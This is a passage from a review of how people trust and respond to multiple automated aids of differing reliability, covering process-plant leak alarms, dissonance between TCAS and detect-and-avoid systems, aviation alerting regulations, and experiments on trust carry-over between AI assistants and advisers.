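| Leave it alone | 9 | 171 | 10.5 | 57 |
| Remove it | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Raise its threshold | 6 | 51 | 27 | 17 |
| Add a ten-minute delay | 9 | 51 | 12 | 17 |
| Downgrade it to a silent list | 9 | 0 | 19.5 | 57 |
| Relocate it to a field technician | 9 | 0 | 15 | 57 |

Removing the detector ends any spillover onto the pump-trip alarm and saves 57 hours of inspections, but leaks run for almost 50 more hours. The extra leakage might be acceptable for water but would not be for a flammable gas.

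Retuning the detector can mean raising its threshold or adding a delay. A higher threshold removes 120 false alarms in this example, but the detector then misses three more leaks. With a delay, the detector alarms only after an abnormal reading has lasted ten minutes. If most false alarms come from brief disturbances, the delay can remove as many of them without missing any more leaks. It adds only 1.5 hours of leakage over the year, so it is a much better choice here, but it would be the wrong choice for a leak that could cause serious harm within ten minutes. Even with the delay, only 15% of leak alarms are correct.

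Downgrading keeps the detector's information but removes the sound. The table assumes that the operator checks a list of warnings every two hours, which adds an average of an hour before each inspection. The operator can deal with the warnings at a quiet moment. But a busy operator may skip the list, so a leak is more likely to go unnoticed when something else has already gone wrong.

If the alarm is relocated to a technician in the field, each leak takes half an hour longer to handle when the technician is not immediately free. The control room becomes quieter, but the inspections still take 57 hours of someone's time. Moving the alarm to another part of the same panel would be cheaper, but the operator would still hear every false alarm. This move might reduce spillover if it made the leak detector look less like part of the pump. Muir and Moray's results make that plausible, although they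 did not test different layouts.

Relocation has another drawback, because the two alarms are more useful together than they seem when judged separately. A leak can starve the pump and make it trip. Suppose that four of the ten leaks cause a trip within an hour, and the other 16 trips happen at random times. In an average year, the detector will give a correct alarm before 3.6 of the leak-related trips. An unrelated trip will follow a false leak alarm within an hour only about 0.3 times (171 × 16/8,760). A leak alarm followed by a trip within an hour is therefore correct about 92% of the time, compared with 5% for all leak alarms.

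After a trip, both alarms help the operator judge what has gone wrong. An operator who has learned to ignore the leak detector, or whose leak alarms now go to somebody else, will miss a good clue. But the calculation assumes that false leak alarms and trips have separate causes. If a pressure surge can both set off the detector and trip the pump, the combination is weaker evidence of a leak.

For a leak that is costly but not immediately dangerous, the best arrangement here would combine several of the options. Engineers could add the delay and send the remaining alarms to the technician, which would give about 16.5 hours of leakage and 17 hours of wasted inspections. The control-room display could show any recent leak warning next to the pump-trip alarm, and sound a high-priority alarm when both occur within an hour, to alert the operator to a possible leak when the evidence is strong.

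None of these figures includes the effect of false leak alarms on how operators respond to pump trips, because the plant studies did not measure it. With only 20 trips a year, a change would take a long time to show up in a plant's records. Engineers could find out sooner by using a training simulator to compare how fast operators respond to the same pump trips under the old and new leak detector arrangements.

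## Alerting systems on the flight deck and in air traffic control

Aircraft designers have added alerting systems to the flight deck one hazard at a time. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about other aircraft, the Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) warns them about terrain, and separate detectors warn them about engine fires. By the late 1990s, as Kuchar explained in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (1998), pilots were starting to get two systems for the same hazard. Enhanced GPWS (EGPWS), which used a terrain database to give earlier warnings, ran alongside the older GPWS. A separate system can be easier to certify, and to train pilots for, than a change to an approved one.

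These systems make errors at different rates, partly because their sensors differ. TCAS estimates the range and altitude of other aircraft from their transponder signals, so it can't detect an aircraft without a transponder. A mistake in the EGPWS database can delay a warning. The same system can also perform differently in different phases of flight. TCAS's designers did not optimise it for approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose, so it gives needless alerts there.

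Air traffic controllers also receive alerts that differ in reliability. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of alerts about conflicting aircraft and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances, meaning that the controller did not need them, at centres that handle cruising aircraft. Nearer airports, the figures were 44% and 61%.

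An alert can be a nuisance even when the equipment worked as its designers intended. Edwards (1976, cited in Gawron's 2019 *Automation in Aviation*) distinguished an alarm's engineering reliability from its credibility to the crew. Edwards also separated problems with individual alarms from problems with the whole alarm system. Two alarms that each work well can still cause trouble if they disagree.

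### Dissonance between alerting systems

Lixia Song and James Kuchar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this problem dissonance. Song's *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* defines it as a conflict in which information from different alerting systems suggests different threat levels, actions or both. One system might show a caution while another shows a warning, or one might recommend a climb and the other a descent.

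Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, trace dissonance to two main causes, differences in logic and sensor error. They treat each possible situation as a point in a state space with one dimension for each relevant quantity, such as distance or speed. In simplified notation, let *s* be the true situation, and let *A*(*s*) and *B*(*s*) be the alert levels that two systems assign to it. If their sensors are perfect, the systems show exactly these levels, which can differ only because the systems use different logic.

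For example, suppose that system A alerts when a collision is less than 30 seconds away, and system B alerts when the other aircraft is less than 2 nautical miles away. At a closing speed of 360 knots, A alerts first, at 3 miles, and B alerts 10 seconds later. At 120 knots, B alerts first, at 2 miles, and A alerts 30 seconds later. The two systems alert together only at 240 knots. Kuchar used a similar two-threshold picture to show that either system may alert first, depending on how quickly each measurement changes.

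Sensor error can cause dissonance even between systems with identical alerting logic. Suppose two copies of the same system have separate sensors with independent errors, and in a given situation they alert with probabilities *a* and *b*. The chance that only one alerts is *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). At the threshold, where each copy is as likely to alert as not, they disagree half the time. Equally reliable aids therefore conflict most often in borderline cases.

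Some dissonance is harmless or even useful. Designers intended EGPWS to alert before GPWS, and pilots learn that an early EGPWS alert without a GPWS alert is normal. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) describes a method for finding the dangerous cases. The method starts from outcomes that must not happen, such as a collision, and works backwards to the situations that could lead to them. If the systems disagree in any of those situations, designers can change the alert thresholds or how the operator is supposed to respond.

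### A worked encounter

Rorie and Fern's NASA study, *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, provides realistic figures for an example. The study combined TCAS II, the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, with a newer "detect and avoid" system for remotely piloted aircraft. The newer system helps the pilot stay "well clear" of other traffic, a wider margin than the one TCAS protects. It also uses radar, so it can detect aircraft without transponders.

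The study counted an aircraft as no longer well clear if another was about 35 seconds from its closest approach and would pass within 450 feet vertically. TCAS issued an advisory at about 25 seconds if the vertical gap was under 600 feet. The advisory was to climb or descend if the aircraft would pass within 350 feet of each other, and otherwise it was preventive, such as "do not climb". The table shows how the original systems would respond 25 seconds before two level aircraft passed, one almost directly above the other.

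| Vertical gap | Detect-and-avoid system | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| Under 350 feet | Recommends a manoeuvre | Commands a climb or descent |
| 350 to 450 feet | Recommends a manoeuvre | Advises against some manoeuvres |
| 450 to 600 feet | At most, advises the pilot to monitor the traffic | Advises against some manoeuvres |
| Over 600 feet | At most, advises the pilot to monitor the traffic | Gives no such advice |

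In the two middle rows, the systems differ even with perfect sensors. In the third row, they also differ in threat level, because TCAS's preventive advisory is a warning and the detect-and-avoid system's monitoring alert is a caution.

The case in the top row can be more dangerous. Suppose a drone and an airliner are flying toward each other at a combined speed of 385 knots, with the airliner 300 feet higher and a light aircraft without a transponder below the drone.

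With 35 seconds left and just under 4 nautical miles between them, the detect-and-avoid system recommends a climb, because a descent would take the drone towards the light aircraft. The pilot sends the command 5.6 seconds later, the average delay in the study's sudden encounters. At 1,500 feet a minute, the drone would climb about 110 feet by the time 25 seconds are left. TCAS may then command a descent, because the airliner is still above and TCAS has no data on the light aircraft.

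A pilot who obeys TCAS must descend towards the light aircraft, but one who keeps climbing may meet the airliner, whose crew will have received a command to climb because the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate their advice. Neither system has malfunctioned, and making either one more reliable at its own task would not resolve the conflict.

Similar conflicts can arise between systems on an airliner. Song and Kuchar (2003), in *Initial efforts toward identifying aviation alerting system dissonance*, studied TCAS together with a proposed system for resolving conflicts between aircraft. They found that in some encounter geometries, a pilot who acted on the new system's alert could trigger an undesirable TCAS advisory. Song's thesis identifies conditions on the new system's manoeuvres that would prevent this.

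Conflicting advice has also contributed to a real collision. In 2002, a controller told the crew of an airliner over Überlingen in Germany to descend. Moments later their TCAS commanded a climb, but they continued to descend. A cargo aircraft on a conflicting course was also descending, as its own TCAS had commanded, and the two aircraft collided.

### How NASA combined the two systems

A workshop of specialists drew up eight rules for combining the detect-and-avoid system with TCAS. The most important rule for the worked encounter stopped the detect-and-avoid system from recommending a climb or descent to regain separation from an aircraft with a transponder, so that TCAS commands would not contradict earlier vertical advice. The workshop also gave TCAS commands priority and their own sounds and symbols, and moved the preventive advisories into the detect-and-avoid system's lowest alert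 level.

Rorie and Fern tested the combination on ten pilots. In the sudden encounters, TCAS commanded a climb or descent 235 times, and the pilots complied 225 times. In 155 of the 235 encounters, Rorie and Fern had placed an aircraft without a transponder in the direction TCAS would command. Nine of the ten refusals occurred because the pilot knew about that aircraft. These refusals were sensible uses of the second system, and they were rare enough that the pilots evidently still relied on TCAS.

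The test does not show that the rules produced the high compliance, because every pilot used the same rules. The pilots had also been trained to put TCAS first and had no other tasks to distract them. Rorie and Fern note that compliance in live flight at similar altitudes has been below 50%, probably because pilots who can see the other aircraft often judge that they don't need to maneuver.

### Conflict and spillover

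Spillover occurs only after an aid has made errors, but two aids can conflict the first time a pilot uses them together, even if neither has ever made an error. An unreliable engine-fire alarm might reduce a pilot's trust in TCAS, but it cannot contradict a TCAS command to descend because it gives no guidance on climbing or descending.

Choosing aids of equal reliability, as Ross advised, might therefore reduce spillover, but many conflicts would remain. The drone pilot in the example encounter would face the same choice even if both systems were 99% reliable. To prevent that conflict, designers have to change what each system recommends and when.

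Conflict can also cause distrust. Kuchar describes a case in which a database error delays EGPWS, so the older GPWS alerts first. A pilot who has learned to expect EGPWS to alert first may doubt the GPWS warning, even though GPWS is working properly.

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports a survey of 108 pilots, whose most common conflicts concerned the weather. Typically, a certified display in the instrument panel disagreed with an uncertified app, and most pilots trusted the certified source. This suggests that pilots can trust two sources to different degrees when the sources clearly differ in status. However, the survey relies on what pilots remember doing, and trusting the certified source is a mistake when the app is right.

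### Using a simpler aid to catch another's failure

If two aids work in different ways, one may also reveal the other's mistakes. Researchers at the University of Western Australia have studied this with a simulated air traffic control task and two kinds of automation. One highlights aircraft that are in conflict or will narrowly miss each other, but leaves the person to resolve any conflict. The other resolves conflicts itself. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) found that people were faster to resolve a conflict the automation had missed if they had been using the kind that only highlights aircraft.

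The same laboratory also tested the highlighting aid and the resolving automation together, in an experiment with 192 participants. Each participant had one or both, and the automation failed once. The table shows how often participants missed the failure, compared with those who had only the resolving automation.

| Automation provided | What failed | Change in the share who missed the failure |
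|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Baseline |
| Both | Resolving | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Highlighting, the simpler aid, helped when it was reliable. When only the automation that resolved conflicts failed, people with highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without it and missed it less often. The highlighted aircraft probably drew their attention to a conflict that the automation was not resolving. This benefit is a good reason to combine different kinds of aids, but a designer who considered only whether their reliabilities matched would overlook it.

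The benefit depends on the two aids failing separately. When the highlighting failed too, participants did worse than with no highlighting at all. The researchers concluded that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they may have taken its absence to mean there was no conflict.

Let *q* be the share of the resolving automation's failures in which the highlighting also fails. From these figures, the expected change in the rate of missed failures is roughly −8(1 − *q*) + 15*q* percentage points, which is zero when *q* is about 35%. The miss rate falls by about 7 points if *q* is 5%, but by only about 2 points if *q* is 25%. If both kinds of automation use the same radar data, a fault in those data could push *q* well above the highlighting aid's ordinary error rate.

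This calculation assumes that people would keep using the highlighting in the same way if it failed often. Each participant experienced only one failure, so the experiment can't test that assumption or show whether repeated errors by one kind of automation would reduce reliance on the other.

### Controllers who hear many false alerts

Working controllers have much longer experience with automation that makes mistakes. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore true ones or respond late. Some aircraft collisions had already been partly attributed to this effect. Rice and another co-author, Keller, had also worked on the gauge experiments that found spillover.

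*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the conference version of the study, describes radar records for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. The researchers checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took and whether the aircraft came too close to each other (a loss of separation). They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses to true alerts or more losses of separation.

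In the laboratory, by contrast, Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less with a traffic alert when it gave more false alarms. One reason for the difference may be that controllers watch the traffic continuously and can judge an alert for themselves. They often acted before the alert sounded.

That habit also limits what the field evidence can show. A controller who has already spotted a conflict will deal with it whether or not the alert is credible. The alert matters most when the controller has overlooked the conflict, but these cases are hard to identify in radar records. The study also had only about 263 true alerts, roughly 53 per facility, so it could have missed a modest effect. Facilities also differ in their traffic and staff, as well as their false alert rates.

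The study did not examine whether false alerts from one system affect how controllers respond to another. Still, if false conflict alerts don't make controllers ignore true ones from the same system, they seem less likely to make controllers ignore a different system. The results are therefore evidence against a general drop in reliance among experienced staff who can check the situation themselves. They are weaker evidence about pilots in cloud, who can't see the other aircraft.

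In a more extreme case from West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in upper airspace over 11 months to be false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, 2024). Controllers there also had other alerts that worked accurately, so their alerts varied widely in reliability. The paper warns that if false conflict alerts shared a sound with other alarms, such as low-altitude warnings, controllers might disregard them all. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

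### FAA and EASA requirements

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates alerts on large aircraft mainly through section 25.1322 of its airworthiness rules. According to the FAA's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), alerts must help the crew identify an abnormal condition and decide what to do about it. Crews must be able to detect and understand alerts easily, even when several occur at once, and an alert must stop when the condition ends.

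The rule also ranks alerts by urgency. A warning calls for immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution for immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory for awareness and possibly a later response. Designers must rank the alerts within the warning and caution categories where necessary, and make them attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. In related guidance, the FAA (2013) says that several similar tones can increase a pilot's workload. An alert sound should also finish before one of equal or lower urgency begins.

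Section 25.1322 requires designers to minimise the effects of nuisance alerts and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. Crews must have a way to silence an alert if a fault in the alerting function makes the alert interfere with safe flying, but this must not be so easy that they silence alerts out of habit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has almost identical requirements in its specification CS 25.1322.

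Suppressing alerts also has risks. Gawron describes a DC-9 wind shear warning system that did not operate for several seconds while the flaps were moving. In 1994, a DC-9 with this system met severe wind shear near Charlotte, North Carolina, while its flaps were moving, and crashed.

Section 25.1322 and CS 25.1322 rank alerts by how urgent the hazard is and do not adjust for how likely the alert is to be correct. Warnings from two systems could have the same priority even if 95% of one system's warnings were correct and only 5% of the other's. The requirements also set no limit on how much the reliability of two systems may differ, and they do not specifically require a manufacturer to measure whether false alerts from a new system change how crews respond to existing systems.

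The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of its Human Factors Design Standard, comes closer. It requires designers to evaluate how new automation interacts with other tools and tasks, and to test it with the complete system in both normal operation and failure. An evaluator could use these provisions to justify a test for spillover, although they don't mention it. For air traffic control alerts, an FAA-sponsored handbook (2025) offers a design process in which controllers, system designers and human factors specialists work together.

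### Adding a less proven aid to a certified cockpit

A designer who wants to add such an aid could work through these steps:

1. Decide whether any certified system already covers the hazard. If one does, Kuchar describes three ways to share the work. Both systems can monitor everything, one can switch off while the other is active, or each can monitor different threats. The last two reduce conflicting alerts, but pilots may need to know which system is protecting them, and the threat level must not jump when control passes from one to the other.

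2. Map the situations in which the two systems would disagree, first with perfect sensors and then with realistic errors. Include what happens after a pilot follows the new aid, because its recommended manoeuvre could trigger a warning from the certified system. Change the new aid first, since a change to the certified system could weaken protection that already works.

3. Let the new aid provide information and leave commands to the certified system. This was how EGPWS and GPWS shared the work in Kuchar's account. If the new aid must recommend manoeuvres, block any that could contradict a certified command, as the NASA workshop did.

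4. Find out which sensors, databases and software the two systems share. A second aid is a poor check on the first if the same fault can disable both.

5. Choose an alert level and sound that suit the new aid's record as well as the urgency of the hazard. If most of its alerts are likely to be false, a visual caution may be better than a warning that sounds like TCAS. Any downgrade still has to meet the regulations and leave the crew enough time to respond.

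6. Test crews with and without the new aid, and measure how they respond to the certified warnings. *Testing and implementing cockpit alerting systems* likewise emphasises the performance of the crew and the alerting system together. Include missions in which the new aid raises false alarms, misses hazards and contradicts the certified system. Compliance is a blunt measure when it is already high. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 91% would take about 380 encounters in each condition, and more if each pilot contributes several. Response times may reveal a problem sooner.

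7. Start with a limited role in service and record how often each type of alert is correct. If the aid later earns a larger role, keep the display familiar where possible. The developers of ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, took this approach. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they designed the new logic to give pilots the same kinds of advice on the same displays, so that most of the existing training would still apply. Where an improved system replaces the old one in this way, pilots also avoid having two systems that can disagree.

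## Consumer automation and AI assistants

Each alerting system on a flight deck has its own name, sounds and training, whereas consumer products often put many functions behind one voice or chat window. Someone may ask the same assistant to dim the lights, plan a journey and correct a letter, although its accuracy may differ greatly between these tasks. Experiments with such products help show when people judge automated components separately and when they treat them as one system.

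### One voice or four in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues suspected that people would separate components better if each seemed like a different character. They had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, the students could move a slider themselves or hand the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name, voice and room.

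The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48 trials, the living-room automation worked 60% of the time, while the automation in the other three rooms still worked perfectly. The table gives the mean results, with the three reliable rooms averaged together.

| Measure | Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
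|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust, from 0 to 100 | Other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Trials automated | Living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Trials automated | Other three rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Trust in the living-room automation fell in both groups. With four voices, trust in the other rooms did not change significantly, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by about 19 points. They count this as system-wide trust, although trust fell in the gauge experiments. They also compare the rise to a result of Ross's, but Ross found an increase for the better aid only with human teammates, and that increase was not significant.

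Lopez and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation but consider it less likely. The students automated only about a third of the first 12 trials, so they had seen each room's automation work about four times when they first rated it. By the end, the one-voice group had seen it work about 24 more times in each reliable room. That much extra evidence should raise trust in a perfect component, whatever happens in the living room. The experiment did not include a group whose four rooms all stayed perfect for 60 trials, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

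If the rise was ordinary learning, the four voices made calibration worse. Students who heard four voices trusted the components to different degrees, but their trust had poorer resolution. They rated the perfect rooms only 18 points above the faulty one, compared with 44 points for students who heard one voice.

The number of voices had no detectable effect on how the students used the automation. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it became unreliable. The average increase in use of the automation in the other rooms came entirely from the one-voice group, which matches the trust ratings, but this difference between the groups was not significant. With 41 people in each group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real difference.

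The assistant always named the room when it reported a failure, so students in both groups knew which component was at fault. The experiment therefore can't show whether separate voices help people locate a fault. The task was also easy, with no time limit, and the students rated their confidence in doing it without help above 90 out of 100.

Lopez and colleagues think this freedom may matter. Experiments that found system-wide trust often put people under time pressure or gave them a difficult second task, which may have left them little choice but to rely on all the automation. Three of the few studies that found component-specific trust also ran over several days, so people had longer experience with each component. But the studies being compared differ in many other ways.

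### Passengers and a false release of oxygen masks

People may also treat separate components as one when they know almost nothing about them. Winter and colleagues asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounded, the oxygen masks dropped, and the pilot explained that the automation controlling the masks had failed and there was no emergency. In the other version, nothing went wrong.

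Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation for the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor. Those who had read about the failure gave lower ratings, and trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

Rice and colleagues gave the same scenario to 94 people in the United States. Another 120 people read about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full, then rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. Calculated from the published statistics, the average rating across all five devices was about 0.6 standard deviations lower after the failure in the European survey, 1.5 lower in the American flight survey and 1.4 lower in the car survey.

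These differences are large, but each average includes the device that failed, so it probably overstates the effect on the other devices. In both American surveys, the drop in trust also varied significantly between devices, which suggests partial spillover more than complete merging.

In *System Wide Trust*, Mehta and Rice asked 392 participants from the United States and India to rate the airline's pilot, co-pilot, flight attendants, maintenance manager and chief executive, as well as its devices. The failed masks lowered trust in both the people and the other devices, and emotion helped to explain the effect.

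Rice and colleagues also found that people who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust in the unrelated devices. This was the only predictor among at least a dozen personal characteristics, and it explained 21% of the variation in lost trust in the flight survey and 18% in the car survey. But participants reported these feelings after rating the devices, so people who had just given low ratings may have described their feelings to match.

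Some of the lost trust may be reasonable. Suppose that 5% of aircraft are badly maintained, and that these are ten times as likely as the others to release the masks falsely. A false release then raises the chance that the aircraft is badly maintained from 5% to about 34%. A passenger who knows nothing else about the landing gear has good reason to trust it less, and to doubt the maintenance manager too.

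Pilots have better evidence about each system than the survey participants had, and they have to act on their trust. The participants had no task and could not use any of the devices, so their ratings can't show whether a pilot would switch off the autopilot or check it more often after the masks failed. In Chancey's alarm experiment, misses changed behaviour but trust did not explain the change, which is another reason not to substitute ratings for measures of behaviour.

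The wording of a scenario may also create part of the effect. Participants read about one failure and immediately rated five devices in the same vehicle, which may have encouraged them to connect the devices. A larger sample does not solve these problems. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Make Predictions About Trust in Transportation Automation*, Winter, Rice and colleagues compared cultures using scenarios with about 780 people, but they still measured what people say about an imagined failure.

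Rice and colleagues expect behaviour to follow the same pattern because the original gauge experiments measured behaviour, but those experiments did not test working pilots.

### One AI across three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to the next. The 240 participants each completed ten trials of each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the six possible task orders. They scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

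On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

Participants carried part of their belief in the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If their belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one.

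Within each task, participants updated their beliefs in the right direction but too little. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian benchmark, which combines a starting belief with new evidence according to the strength of each. If a person starts with belief *b* and gives it as much weight as *n*₀ past answers, then after seeing *k* correct answers out of *n* they should believe

(*n*₀*b* + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*)

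The researchers estimated *n*₀ by asking people how their belief would change if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. People's beliefs then moved about half as far as the benchmark required. Errors in estimating *n*₀ would also lower this figure, so people may have been somewhat more responsive than it suggests.

As an example of carry-over, suppose two people begin with a belief of 60% and give it the weight of ten past answers. One starts with the picture questions and sees nine correct answers out of ten, while the other starts with grammar and sees three.

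| Stage | Picture questions first | Grammar first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 60% | 60% |
| Bayesian belief after ten answers | 75% | 45% |
| Belief after updating at half the Bayesian rate | 67.5% | 52.5% |

The two people now differ by 15 points. If both go on to travel planning, the carry-over estimates predict that their starting beliefs will differ by 4.4 to 6.5 points, although they will see the same AI do the same task. If they both then see six correct travel plans out of ten and again update at half the Bayesian rate, a gap of 4.4 points will shrink only to 3.3.

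The effect on behaviour would be small. In the researchers' model of delegation, if someone is equally likely to delegate a question to the AI or not, a belief 4.4 points higher makes them about 2 percentage points more likely to delegate it. A gap of 6.5 points makes them about 3 percentage points more likely.

Some of the measured carry-over may reflect general optimism about AI rather than spillover between tasks. An optimistic person will tend to give high ratings at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if they learned nothing from the first. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, a 10-point difference predicted a change of only 0.4 points, which was not significant. However, this check probably underestimates carry-over, because each person changed task only twice and a high starting belief in the second task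 also raises the belief at the end of it.

The random task order gives better evidence. Participants' starting beliefs were 0.088 points higher for each extra point of accuracy in the previous task, so their starting beliefs for travel planning would be about 5 points higher after the 90% task than after the 30% one (95% confidence interval about 3 to 8 points). Carry-over therefore seems real but modest. This comparison still can't fully separate accuracy from subject matter, because grammar was always the least accurate task and pictures the most accurate.

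When one AI does all three tasks, success in one is some evidence that the AI is good in general. Participants did not know that the researchers had fixed its accuracy on each task separately, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating starting afresh with each task as the rational benchmark. Judging one algorithm by the success of another, unconnected one would be harder to justify.

### Unrelated algorithms and human advisers

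In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed a survey-based experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to test whether watching one algorithm perform badly makes people averse to unrelated ones. They proposed that the effect works through "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. They also examined whether divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, changes the effect.

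Biswas and colleagues report that the poor algorithm made people less willing to use the others, and that collective efficacy helped explain why. This finding supports the idea of spillover between unrelated algorithms, but a short survey-based conference paper is a weak basis for estimating how much an operator's reliance would fall.

Biswas and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis on moral judgements. After one AI behaved harmfully, participants extended their distrust to AIs in general more than they did to people after one person behaved harmfully. People may group systems together because they are all categorised as "AI", even when they have nothing else in common.

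People seem to separate a human adviser from an AI more easily. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser failed to notice an invalid course, but either the adviser or an AI always corrected the timetable before the end. The errors lowered trust in the adviser, while trust in the AI stayed fairly stable and did not rise when the AI caught the mistake.

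*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 219 people whose human expert had AI support. The expert's failures lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. If about half of these participants saw a failure, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.38 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also did not test whether the failures affected trust in the expert significantly more than trust in the AI.

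In Mehta and Rice's oxygen-mask survey, by contrast, a machine's failure lowered trust in people. Those participants had almost no separate information about the crew, whereas participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues saw who had made the mistake and, in some conditions, saw the AI correct it. Direct evidence about each source, along with the obvious difference between a person and a program, may help people judge the sources separately.

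### Several AI advisers on one judgement

When several AIs advise on the same judgement, people can rely less on one of them without trusting it less. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) illustrates this with 69 people who made forecasts, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. When they saw advice only from an "enterprise AI", it had a weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts, and their first forecasts had the remaining 0.35. Advice from a "personal AI" alone had a weight of 0.55. When people saw both, the weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for their first forecasts.

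When a second AI was added, the weight on the enterprise AI fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but the total weight on AI advice stayed at 0.65. People seem to have split the same amount of reliance between the two AIs. A designer who saw only the drop might conclude that the second AI had damaged trust in the enterprise AI.

Whether this division is sensible depends on each source's accuracy. If the three sources' errors are unbiased and independent, the most accurate forecast weights each source in inverse proportion to its error variance, which is the average squared error. The weights of 0.37 and 0.28 would then be right if the personal AI's typical error was about 15% larger than the enterprise AI's. If it was twice as large, the enterprise AI should have had four times the weight. Dividing reliance almost equally therefore works well only when the advisers are similarly accurate.

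Even equally accurate advisers can be difficult to combine. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, recruited 348 people online to predict incomes, reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. In the part that varied the number of advisers, people gave an initial answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right on 35 of the 50 test cases (70%).

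Small panels of AIs helped people more than a single AI did, but larger panels did not help any further. People relied too much on the AIs when most or all of them agreed. One dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

If the AIs were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so a fifth opinion should still have helped. Three that all agreed would be right about 93% of the time. But the AIs were decision trees trained on data from the same 500 cases, and they probably shared some errors. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence, and people who treat it as three separate confirmations will trust it too much. A panel of aids can therefore be hard to use well even when the aids are similarly reliable.

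*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined the related case of splitting one AI's advice by the type of data behind it. The AI was right 75% of the time. People followed 68% of its correct advice and 56% of its incorrect advice in one condition, and 77% and 65% in another. The gap was about 12 points in the first condition and 13 in the second, so the presentation mainly changed how often people followed the AI.

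By these figures, people were right about 62% of the time in the first condition and 67% in the second, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. Accuracy improved because people followed a fairly good AI more often, and they were hardly better at recognising its mistakes. Similarly, reliability information in the gauge tasks improved performance without making people treat the aids very differently.

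These experiments do not establish whether a poor AI adviser reduces trust in a good one. Tsuchiya and Baba used equally accurate AIs, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used one AI. The forecasting weights show how people divided their reliance, but not whether one AI's errors changed their opinion of the other. A direct test would compare pairs of AIs of similar reliability with pairs of differing reliability, and report reliance on the good AI separately for cases where the two AIs agree and cases where they conflict.

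### One assistant for an operator's whole console

The lesson most likely to apply to operators is that putting many functions behind one interface encourages people to trust them all equally. A control-room assistant might summarise logs, diagnose faults and suggest procedures under one name. Its past accuracy on summaries could then affect how much the operator trusts its diagnoses, even if separate software produces them.

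The carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found is the best evidence for this. The smart-home results also indicate that the interface can affect trust, but they do not show that a single voice makes people distrust functions that work well.

Over-trust may be the greater danger when a team adds a new function to a popular assistant. Operators who have seen hundreds of accurate summaries may trust the assistant's first diagnoses too much. The team could require operators to check each diagnosis independently until the new function has its own track record.

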